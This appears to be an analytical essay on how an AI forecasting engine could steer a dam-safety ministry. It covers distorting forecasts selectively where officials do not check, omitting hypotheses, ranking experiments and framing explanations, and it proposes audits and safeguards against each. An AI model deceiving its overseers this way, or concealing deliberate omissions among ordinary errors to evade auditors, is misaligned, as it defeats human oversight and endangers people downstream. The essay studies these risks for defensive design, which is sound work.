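A fixed threshold concentrates the effect of an error on a few cases. Suppose a ministry has 100 dams whose honest risks are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and it drains a reservoir when the reported risk reaches 10%. Five dams have risks between 9% and 10%. If the engine overstates every risk by one point, the ministry drains those five reservoirs and treats the other 95 as it would have anyway. Now suppose the ministry decides by lottery instead, and the chance of draining rises steadily from 0% at no risk to 100% at a risk of 20%. The same error then adds 5 percentage points to each reservoir's chance of being drained, so the ministry again drains about five extra reservoirs on average.

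An error that affects every dam has the same effect under both rules, but an agent that chooses which forecasts to distort needs fewer small errors under the fixed threshold. It can get all five reservoirs drained by distorting five forecasts and giving the rest honestly. Under the lottery, it has to distort all 100 forecasts by a point, or a few by much more, to get the same result. Distorting all 100 gives an auditor twenty times as many errors to find.

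Near a well-chosen threshold, however, a wrong decision costs little by the ministry's own standards. Suppose a dam failure would cost $1 billion, and draining the reservoir would cost $100 million and remove the risk. Draining is worthwhile when the risk is at least 10%. At an honest 9%, leaving the reservoir full has an expected cost of $90 million, so draining it wastes only $10 million on average. In general, if the honest risk is *p*, the threshold *t* and the cost of failure L, the wrong choice has an expected cost of

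|*t* − *p*| × L.

An agent can reverse the decision only if *p* and *t* differ by no more than its posterior weight *w*. Its lie about one dam can therefore cost the ministry at most *w* × L on average, or $20 million for an agent with 2% of the weight. Even an agent that fully controls whether the reservoir is drained may do only modest expected damage.

This limits the harm from decisive answers only if the threshold reflects all the losses at stake. Virginia's threshold wasn't calculated that way. The legislature wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders, and the commission set the cutoff to achieve that, so a defendant near it was not necessarily a close call. The ministry may also have left something out, such as the effect on farmers who depend on the water. If the character is trying to affect something the ministry left out, the $20 million ceiling doesn't cover the resulting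 harm. Losses also add up if the same character distorts the figures for many dams.

None of these experiments tested a forecaster that chose when to mislead. The court scores came from fixed formulas, the probabilities in the voting game were random, and the poor assistant had instructions to reason badly but not to bring about a particular outcome. Their averages could be badly misleading about an agent that does pursue one. Suppose officials accept the engine's figure without question in 10 decisions out of 100 and check it carefully in the other 90. A false figure in a randomly chosen decision would succeed about 10% of the time. If an agent could tell from the question which officials were short of time or had no other source, it could lie only in those 10 cases and succeed in nearly all of them.

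Researchers could measure how much an agent gains by choosing when to lie. In a simulated ministry, they could let a red team alter five out of 100 forecasts by one percentage point each, then compare the decisions this changed with those changed by five random alterations. They couldn't measure this gain in a trial that used only honest forecasts.

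## Choosing which hypotheses people see

An engine can mislead the ministry without distorting any single probability if it never mentions the most important possible cause. Suppose the honest 9% risk for the dam comes mostly from seepage, which is water working its way through the ground under the foundation. The probability of seepage is 0.2. The chance that the dam fails within a year is 41% with seepage and 1% without it, so the honest average is

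0.2 × 0.41 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.09.

Now suppose a simple engine averages over a list of proposed explanations, and nobody has proposed seepage. The only explanation on the list is that the foundation is dry. The engine correctly calculates that this explanation has a probability of 0.8 and that the chance of failure is 1% if it is true. But it then treats the list as complete, so it reports a 1% chance of failure, which is eight percentage points too low.

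An agent that only had a share in the average could hardly do this. It would need 89% of the posterior weight to lower the answer from 9% to 1%, while a character that controls the list needs no posterior weight. Leaving out the dry foundation instead would raise the answer to 41%, but no selection from these two explanations can give a figure below 1% or above 41%.

In this case the ministry would leave the reservoir full at either 1% or 9%, so the omission doesn't change its decision. If the probability of seepage were 0.25, the honest answer would be 11%, and the omission would stop the ministry from draining the reservoir. Even at 9%, a ministry that knew about the possible seepage might pay for a few pressure gauges under the dam, but a report of 1% that doesn't mention seepage gives it no reason to do so.

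### Sampling, ranking and learned proposals

How easily a character can keep seepage off the list depends on how the engine fills the list. The engine could draw explanations at random, each with a chance equal to its probability. If seepage has a probability of 20%, ten draws miss it with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, and twenty draws miss it about 1% of the time. If outside code makes the draws and the probabilities are undistorted, the character cannot influence which explanations appear, except through the chance that a draw comes from its own explanation. To hide seepage, it would have to distort seepage's probability, and even halving that to 10% would raise the chance that ten draws miss it to only 35%.

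But random draws don't account for how much an explanation matters. If a defect would certainly destroy the dam but has a probability of only 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 draws will include it.

The engine could instead list the most probable explanations. This involves no randomness, but the result depends on how someone has divided the possibilities. Suppose three harmless explanations of the dam's condition have probabilities of 40%, 25% and 15%, and seepage has 20%. A list of the top three includes seepage. If the engine splits seepage into four locations with 5% each, the top three are all harmless. A character that controlled the categories could therefore remove seepage from the list without misreporting any probability.

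Both methods also need the probabilities of a vast number of explanations before the engine can choose any. A learned proposer, a network that predicts which explanations matter for a given question, avoids this. A good one would nearly always propose seepage, which has only 20% of the probability but accounts for 91% of the risk. An engine can correct for a network that proposes some explanations too often by weighting each draw by the explanation's probability divided by its chance of being proposed. The corrected average will be right in the long run whether the network proposes seepage half the time or once in 1,000 draws, but in the second case ten draws will miss seepage 99% of the time. If the network never proposes seepage, no weighting can help. A learned proposer therefore gives a character by far the most freedom.

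### What the Predictor's check catches

In Scientist AI, a learned proposer called the Explainer suggests hypotheses, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are. If the Explainer proposes "Water is seeping under the foundation", the Predictor treats the statement as true in about a fifth of the samples, and the average is about 9%. If a character invents a danger, such as explosives hidden in the dam, the Predictor gives it a probability near zero, so it hardly affects the answer.

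Fornasiere and colleagues compare this arrangement to a long tradition in computer science of pairing a powerful but untrusted prover with a limited but trustworthy verifier. A verifier who checks every line of a proof will not accept an invalid one, but can't make the prover reveal a proof it has withheld. In mathematics this usually does little harm, because the conjecture stays open. But an engine that overlooks a cause of failure may report a low risk when it should report that the question is unanswered.

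A perfect Predictor would remove the problem. Suppose the Explainer proposes only the statement "The spillway gates work". The true chance of failure when the gates work includes the chance of seepage, so a perfect Predictor would account for seepage even if no statement mentioned it, and the average would still be 9%. Scientist AI is therefore less sensitive to omitted hypotheses than the simple engine. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real network's one-pass answers can be incoherent, and brittle on unfamiliar questions. If the network accounts for seepage only when a statement mentions it, omitting that statement moves the answer back towards 1%.

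Their safety theorem covers this error. They count the averaged answer as the Predictor's output, so an omission that lowers estimates of harm is a departure from the honest posterior. The list of hypotheses is less well covered, because the Guardrail's formula includes only the effects of releasing the number and has no term for what people might do after reading the statements released with it.

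### A hypothesis that nobody has stated

The only hypotheses the Explainer must propose are that the claims recorded in the query are true. If the ministry attaches an inspector's letter saying that water is seeping under the dam, the Explainer must include seepage. Readers can learn of the possibility even from a letter in which the dam's owner denies any seepage, because the Explainer must then include "There is no seepage". If the Predictor gives that a probability of 80%, readers can infer a 20% probability of seepage.

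The rule is weaker if the inspector's letter is in an archive rather than in the query. Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to search databases, and any document it finds must go through contextualization before the Predictor uses it. If a learned component chooses the searches, its training must reward it for improving the Predictor's accuracy, not for what happens in the world. But the system will search for signs of seepage only if something in it first raises seepage as a possibility.

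The rule doesn't apply if nobody has ever suggested seepage. For example, the water pressure under the dam may have risen slightly every spring without any engineer realizing that this points to seepage. People would most want an engine's help in cases like this. Training should teach the Explainer to propose the statements most relevant to a question, so an honest Explainer would probably suggest seepage. But that is only a learned tendency, and a character could depart from it for a single dam.

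Inspecting the explanation would help less against omissions than against false arguments. Bengio and colleagues argue that if a network can put an agent's plan into words, the plan should show up in some of the Explainer's proposals. They add that training penalises a plausible rationale that doesn't support its conclusion, because its probabilities will be inconsistent. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly expect goals to be harder to hide when predictions have to pass through a causal model that people can read. These are good reasons to expect that a character would struggle to argue for a false conclusion, but they apply much less to a list of true, relevant and consistent statements that omits one. Someone would need to know about dams to notice the omission. An auditor who compared the lists for 500 dams might have more success, for example by noticing that seepage was missing only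 for the dams on one river.

A more direct check is to ask the Predictor for the remainder, which is the probability that the dam has a serious defect that none of the statements describes. The honest answer is 20%, and the Predictor can give it without naming the defect. Even the simple engine could use this answer. Its list covers 0.8 of the probability, and the missing 0.2 could carry any chance of failure from 0% to 100%, so the honest risk must be between 0.8% and 20.8%. The Scaffold could report that range, or keep requesting proposals until the remainder fell below 1%. I think any engine with a learned proposer should routinely check the remainder, although a network that gives too little weight to seepage when it isn't mentioned may also underestimate the remainder.

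Using several proposers would help too. The Predictor can discard bad suggestions, so only one proposer needs to name seepage. If three independent proposers each missed it 20% of the time, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time. But proposers built from the same pretrained model might share a character, in which case they wouldn't be independent. The ministry's engineers could also add hypotheses from a standard checklist of dam failures. The checklist would certainly include seepage, but it wouldn't help with a kind of failure nobody had thought of.

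### Evidence on AI tools and research topics

Scientists regularly choose which hypotheses to investigate, so research is a good place to look for AI's effects on that choice. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify the 310,957 papers that applied AI methods. They represented papers as points in a space where similar papers lie close together, and measured the diameter of the region that a random batch of papers covered.

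Batches of AI papers covered a region with a median diameter 4.63% smaller than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that AI work gathers around popular results without forming a connected new field. Individual scientists had a strong incentive to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

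This comparison doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics. AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, and a narrower range among them doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of the tools were older methods for analysing data, such as support vector machines, which don't suggest hypotheses. The study is better evidence about which questions attract people with new tools than about how people respond to an engine's suggestions.

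*AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) evaluates short research hypotheses from 33 language models in 40 subfields, from computer science to medicine. In one condition, the model read a fixed set of papers that the researchers had chosen. In the other, it received only the name of the subfield and could make up to ten calls to a tool for finding and reading papers. Three AI critics scored every hypothesis from 1 to 10 on five qualities, and had to compare it with earlier papers before judging its originality.

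Models that chose their own reading produced hypotheses that were more feasible, clearer and more specific, but not more original. The average originality score changed by −0.14, which was not statistically significant. The strongest models gained more than a point overall, while the weakest did worse. If people prefer feasible and specific proposals, as funders often do, a capable proposer with a search tool could become more persuasive without having better ideas. But the critics were AI systems, and nobody tested whether scientists would follow the suggestions. A benchmark that scores one hypothesis at a time also can't detect when a model has left out a better one.

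Some systems already carry proposals through to experiments. Mo and colleagues describe "AI scientists" that combine literature review, hypotheses, experiments and writing in a single process, and Hao and colleagues mention automated laboratories run by ChatGPT that have helped chemists and materials scientists do more experiments. According to Mo and colleagues, people still supply most of the starting ideas or choose which of the system's hypotheses to pursue. They also cite 2025 work by Si and colleagues that found AI-generated ideas often turn out worse in practice than they first seemed. That should make laboratories cautious about accepting proposals for now, but they will probably become less cautious if the proposals improve.

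### Telling narrowing from steering

None of this evidence suggests that a model had a goal for science. Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, original impact and funding had almost no relation to how much AI work it attracted, while the amount of available data seemed to matter a lot. Their project page, the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, attributes this to local incentives that push scientists to optimise what they already know. An engine trained on the resulting papers could easily learn the same pattern. It might overlook seepage at dams with few instruments simply because its data contain few such examples. That would be an error and not influence under the definition used in the dam example, although the harm to people living below the dam could be the same.

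A character that was steering would leave out hypotheses because of what people would do with them. Researchers could test for this by holding the evidence fixed and changing the stakes. For example, they could ask about several thousand dams. For half of them, they would tell the engine that the ministry drains any reservoir with a reported risk of 10%, and for the other half, that the answer is only for an archive. If the Explainer omits seepage 5% of the time in both groups, it has a blind spot, but if it omits seepage 5% of the time for the archive and 30% of the time for the ministry, it is responding to the consequences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller gap, such as 5% versus 7%, the researchers would need roughly 2,200 dams in each group.

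A character could also hide deliberate omissions among the engine's ordinary blind spots. If people expect the engine to miss seepage at 5% of dams, the character could keep to that rate but choose which dams. The test would reveal this only if its two groups differed in something the character cared about, and the researchers might not know what that was.

### Experiments as a check and as a scarce resource

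Hypotheses usually have less immediate effect than probabilities, because someone has to test them before they change much. The ministry can drain a reservoir within days of reading a probability, but it would probably drill a borehole before it rebuilt a foundation. Testing protects people from false hypotheses. If the engine proposes a defect that doesn't exist, the ministry will drill and find nothing, and after this happens several times it will take the engine's proposals less seriously.

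The same tests don't protect against omission, because the ministry won't drill a borehole to test a hypothesis that nobody proposed. Each test also uses money and time that could have gone to another. Suppose the ministry can investigate one possible defect a year. The character proposes three minor defects, with honest probabilities of 10%, 8% and 5%, and leaves out seepage. The ministry investigates those three over three years. If the list had included seepage, at 20%, the ministry would have started there and repaired any damage it found.

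If seepage is present and the chance of failure stays at 41% a year, the dam has a 79% chance of failing during those three years. The probability of seepage is only 0.2, so the omission adds about 15 percentage points to the three-year risk. The character added this risk by proposing three reasonable investigations, each with an accurate probability.

A proposer gains more influence from directing experiments when fewer can be run. A program can test thousands of conjectures about whole numbers in an hour, so their order hardly matters. But a hospital may be able to run only one large trial of treatments for a rare disease in ten years, so the ranking of treatments matters much more. Automated laboratories could make experiments less scarce, which would reduce the power a proposer has from ranking hypotheses, but not the power it has from leaving them out. If a laboratory ran every proposal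 automatically, people would also no longer check which ones deserved testing.

Choosing experiments also affects what later engines learn. Consequence-invariant training gives a Predictor no reward for manipulating future data, but Bengio and colleagues also need the dataset to become more informative about the world as it grows and to be free of deliberate selection. If nobody proposes seepage, nobody installs gauges under the dam, and the next dataset contains no pressure readings from there. The next Explainer is then even less likely to propose seepage. The ministry could interrupt this cycle by reserving a fixed share of its inspections, perhaps one in five, for defects that its own engineers suggest before they see the engine's list.

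## What the wording of an explanation adds

Even if the engine's list of hypotheses includes seepage and every probability the ministry receives is honest, a character that writes the accompanying explanation can still choose how to present the facts.

Under the ministry's fixed rule, the explanation has no effect on the decision, because the number is 9% whatever text surrounds it. Wording matters when an official can use judgement, as the judges in Wisconsin and Virginia could. In such cases, the baseline for the character's influence is an honest explanation with the same number.

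Posterior weight doesn't limit this influence in the way it limits a probability, because an engine can't average two paragraphs.

### Five reports with the same number

The character here wants the reservoir drained. All five reports give the same 9% risk.

| Version | Text of the report |
|---|---|
| Honest | The dam has a 9% chance of failing this year. There is a 20% chance that water is seeping under it. With seepage, the chance of failure is 41%, and without it 1%. Pressure gauges would show within a month whether water is seeping. Draining the reservoir would cost $100 million. |
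| Framing | The same facts, but "failing" becomes "collapsing catastrophically" and the cost becomes "only $100 million". |
| Emphasis | The same facts, but the report opens with the 41%, spends three paragraphs on the flood that would follow, and puts the 1% in a subordinate clause near the end. |
| Omission | The same report without the sentence about pressure gauges, so that draining and waiting look like the only options. |
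| False reasoning | The honest report plus one sentence: "At 9% a year, the dam will probably fail within ten years." |

Either water is seeping or it isn't, and most of the 9% risk of failure in the first year comes from the case where it is. If nothing else changes, the risk over ten years is 0.2 × (1 − 0.59^10) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.99^10), or about 28%. Treating each year as a new, independent 9% risk would give 61%, and this mistake is easy to miss.

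In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested which of these methods language models use when they have a goal. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an institution advises someone on a decision, each with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, first as a neutral adviser and then on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more students to enrol. The instructions never told the models to mislead anyone.

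The models almost never responded to the goal by leaving out unfavourable facts. Even in the model with the largest shift, the change was one statement in about every eleven summaries. The goal instead changed the order and framing of the facts. Depending on the model, a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one 4 to 17 percentage points more often. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every fact is worded to suit the goal, framing moved by 0.15 to 0.30.

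An auditor who only checked the dam report for missing facts would therefore probably find nothing wrong. But it is easy to include all the facts in a summary when there are only six short ones, and omission might be more common with sixty. Giannouris and colleagues measured only the texts, so their results don't show how much the changes would affect a reader.

### How far text can move people

The largest effects come from conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first three of their four experiments, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who might be a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

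The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems exceeded that by 4.6 points. Professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, moved people by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than the AI systems did.

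The fourth experiment measured an action, how much of a £1 bonus people chose to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had trained against it, though it still moved people by nearly 10 points. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.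 This is a correlation between groups, and the slower AI also gave people more time to think, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation.

Accuracy mattered much less. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up, which suggests that readers can't be relied on to notice false claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also reports that telling a Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so a character probably wouldn't gain much by inventing facts when it has plenty of real ones.

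The effects fade. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the same policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. There was no detectable effect on new donations after four and a half months. This fading would help if the ministry were forming a policy on dams over several years, but not much if an official opens the sluice gates a few days after reading the report.

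### What an explanation adds to a verdict

Attaching a paragraph to a number, as the engine does, is very different from holding a conversation about policy. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the engine's situation. In it, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labelled the headline true or false, and participants could change their answer. About half of the labels were wrong. One group saw only the label, and the other also saw an explanation of about a sentence, written by GPT-3.

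A wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the label caused about 70% of the total shift and the explanation about 30%. For an inference engine, this would mean that honest probabilities remove most of the danger, but deceptive explanations could still cause a substantial part of it.

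Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. I wouldn't conclude from this that lies are inherently more convincing. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three away from it. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

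Some deceptive explanations supported the label if one accepted their premises, while others were illogical and only appeared to support it. The illogical ones produced 0.35 points less belief in false headlines than the logical ones, but had no clear effect on true headlines. This suggests that readers catch some bad reasoning when they can see it, which they can't do when they see only the label.

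Quiz experiments show the same pattern on questions with a right answer. According to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people paid to talk quiz takers into wrong answers lowered the quiz takers' accuracy to 62.4%, 7.8 percentage points below that of people who worked alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered it further, and it also raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for the right answers.

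### Misleading with true statements

The deceptive explanations so far could include false claims. A character limited to accurate ones would have fewer arguments available, and one experiment suggests how much less persuasive it would be. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. When GPT-4o was free to lie, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100. When the researchers instructed it to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points.

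Part of this drop occurred because the model refused to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations, and often argued against it instead. Where it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. A character with a firm goal wouldn't change sides, so 64% may be the better guide to what such a character could achieve. But that figure is somewhat too high, because about 6% of the claims were still false despite the instruction.

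Nearly all of these theories were false, so the model used mostly true statements to support a false conclusion. Psychologists call this *paltering*, and it is harder to detect than lying because a fact-checker can approve every sentence. The same method would probably work better in the dam case, where there are respectable arguments for draining and the character needs to exaggerate only slightly.

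The damage was easy to undo when someone knew about it. After the AI corrected the false claims in a second conversation, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Paltering, however, may not involve any false claims, in which case a correction would have to supply the missing context.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied the opposite case, where an AI argues people out of conspiracy theories. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time, with 2,193 participants across two experiments. The reduction in belief persisted when the AI was told to inform instead of persuade, when its answers were half as long, when participants knew it would try to change their minds, and when a single message replaced the conversation. The reduction was substantially smaller only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

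This suggests that most of the persuasive effect comes from facts, and much less from tone and rapport. If so, a character that can't change the facts lacks its most effective means of persuasion. But it can still decide which facts get the most space. The study didn't test the effect of that choice, only the effect of removing the facts altogether.

There is less direct evidence on framing. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports 2,400 human judgements of true and false claims that a model had reworded in various styles, such as emotional or prestigious. The style affected how often people accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but had no statistically significant effect on how often they accepted true ones (p = 0.23). The first result is only just significant, and the two p-values don't show that false claims are more sensitive to framing than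 true ones.

### From persuasion experiments to a dam report

An inference engine gives one short explanation, while most of these systems held a conversation. That difference matters less than it seems, because a single tailored message also worked in *Just the Facts*. But that message responded to reasons the participant had just written down. The engine would have much less information about the official unless his question revealed his concerns.

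The experimenters also told most of their systems to persuade. An honest engine has no such instruction, but a simulated agent with a goal would try to persuade without being told. The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to what a capable agent could do if it wrote the text, but not to how likely it is to write it.

A bigger difference is that none of these experiments fixed an honest probability and varied only the text around it. The policy discussions concerned values as well as facts, and participants had no stated probability to rely on. An official who has read "9%" and knows that his ministry acts at 10% should be harder to sway than someone with a vague opinion about a tax. A ten-point shift on an attitude scale also doesn't mean a ten-point change in the chance of acting. My guess is that the effect of wording alone is well below the figures for conversations. To test this,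 researchers could randomly assign officials to the five versions of the dam report and compare their decisions. If 30% of them would drain the reservoir after reading the honest version, detecting a rise to 35% would take about 1,400 readers per version.

Expertise may protect people less than one would hope. In the headline experiment, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. In the study of reworded claims, framing affected only people who found the topic familiar. Both studies relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, not on training such as a dam engineer's. None of these experiments tested what happens when an expert has time to check the evidence, as an engineer with a week to read the inspection records would.

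Feedback seems to matter more than general caution. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions in science and logic and then discussed five of their answers with an AI. For some participants the AI always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation later followed the AI that had always been right 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. A ministry gets little feedback on a report that a dam has a 9% chance of failing, and none on whether the report's wording misled it.

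### Explanations made of scored statements

In Scientist AI, the explanation is a list of statements with probabilities rather than free prose. Bengio and colleagues require every statement to be either true or false.

This removes fabrication, as long as the Predictor is honest, because the reader sees a probability near zero beside an invented claim. It also exposes false reasoning that is explicitly stated. "The dam will fail within ten years" would appear with a probability of about 28%, which contradicts the claim that it will probably fail. It should also remove the crudest framing, such as "The risk is alarming", because such statements aren't clearly true or false.

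More careful framing can survive the Predictor's scoring. "A failure would devastate the town below" is either true or false, and its honest probability may be 97%. The character can also leave an inference unspoken by listing the 9% annual risk next to the statement that the dam has to last another ten years. The official may then do the wrong multiplication himself, and the Predictor can't score his false conclusion because the explanation never states it.

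Selection is the biggest remaining problem. Consider this explanation, in which every probability is honest:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Seepage has destroyed other dams of this type. | 99% |
| An inspector reported damp soil below this dam in 2019. | 98% |
| The water pressure under the dam rises every spring. | 97% |
| A failure would flood the town within an hour. | 95% |
| Water is seeping under this dam now. | 20% |

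The important line is the last, but it follows four alarming statements that are almost certainly true. If the number of claims persuades people, as it seemed to in the policy conversations, splitting one concern into several statements would make it look stronger. The second line also shows a limit of separating claims from facts. The 98% is the probability that the inspector made the report, but a hurried reader could take it as the probability that he was right.

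Readers can also overestimate the probability of a chain of reasoning. If an argument needs five steps and each has a probability of 90%, a reader may be about 90% confident in the whole argument. The probability that all five steps hold is only 59% if they are independent, and could be from 50% to 90% depending on how they are related. The Scaffold could prevent this mistake by asking the Predictor for the probability of the whole chain and printing it beside the steps.

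Ordinary code could also take over the ordering. For each statement, the Scaffold could calculate how much the answer would change, on average, if someone found out whether the statement was true. For seepage, the estimate would rise from 9% to 41% with probability 0.2 and fall to 1% with probability 0.8. The average change is

0.2 × 32 + 0.8 × 8 = 12.8 percentage points.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the spillway gates are stuck, which would raise the risk of failure to 15%. Checking the gates would change the estimate by only about 0.6 points on average. Seepage would therefore come first and the gates much lower down, and the statement about other dams would be left out because everybody already knows it is true. The character would lose control over the order and emphasis of the statements, and most of its control over which ones are included. It could still fail to propose a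 statement, just as it could omit a hypothesis.

However, this rule favours statements that affect the estimate and ignores those that affect only the choice, such as a statement that pressure gauges are available. The ministry would therefore need a separate list of options that the engine must always cover. Someone would also have to check the wording of each statement, because "fail" and "collapse catastrophically" count as the same event in the calculation.

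### Fixed templates and numbers without text

A fixed template restricts the character further. People write the sentences once, and the Scaffold fills in the blanks: "The chance that this dam fails within a year is __. The largest known contributor is __, with a probability of __." The character can't choose adjectives, change the order or write three paragraphs about the flood. Any slant in the template appears in every report, and critics can find it by reading one page. The character can still influence what goes in the blanks, but this gives it far fewer bits to work with than free text would.

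However, a template can only express what its designers expected. If the engine detects that two harmless repairs have combined to weaken the dam, the template may have no blank for that. A free-text field would solve the problem, but it would also let the character choose its own words again. A reasonable compromise would be to use the template for routine decisions and send unusual cases to specialists, who would read the scored statements.

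The ministry could also ask for the number alone, which removes the influence of wording. This may be the right choice when software acts on the number or when nobody would read the explanation carefully. But leaving out the explanation doesn't make people sceptical. In the headline experiment, an unexplained label caused most of the shift in belief.

Leaving out the explanation also makes errors much harder to find. Suppose the 9% depends on a pressure reading from a gauge that the ministry's engineers know is faulty. An engineer who sees the reading mentioned in the explanation can object within minutes, but if she sees only "9%", she may have no reason to suspect an error. Jones and colleagues found some support for this. When the AI only stated an answer, people were no more likely to follow a right answer than a wrong one. In conversations, people who had been very confident in their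 own answers were moved more by true arguments than by false ones. But conversations were also more persuasive overall, so the text that helped these people judge the AI also gave it more power to mislead.

None of these experiments tested a fixed template, so nobody knows how much of the benefit of an explanation a template keeps. For the dam, I would release the number and a template by default, give the scored statements to any engineer who wanted them, and keep free prose out of the decision.

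The ministry could also measure how often the explanations change decisions. An official would first see only the number and record what he intended to do, then read the explanation and make his final decision. If explanations changed 3% of decisions on most rivers and 20% on one, auditors would know to read that river's reports first. The difference might have an innocent cause, such as an unusual type of dam, which they could check against the inspection records.
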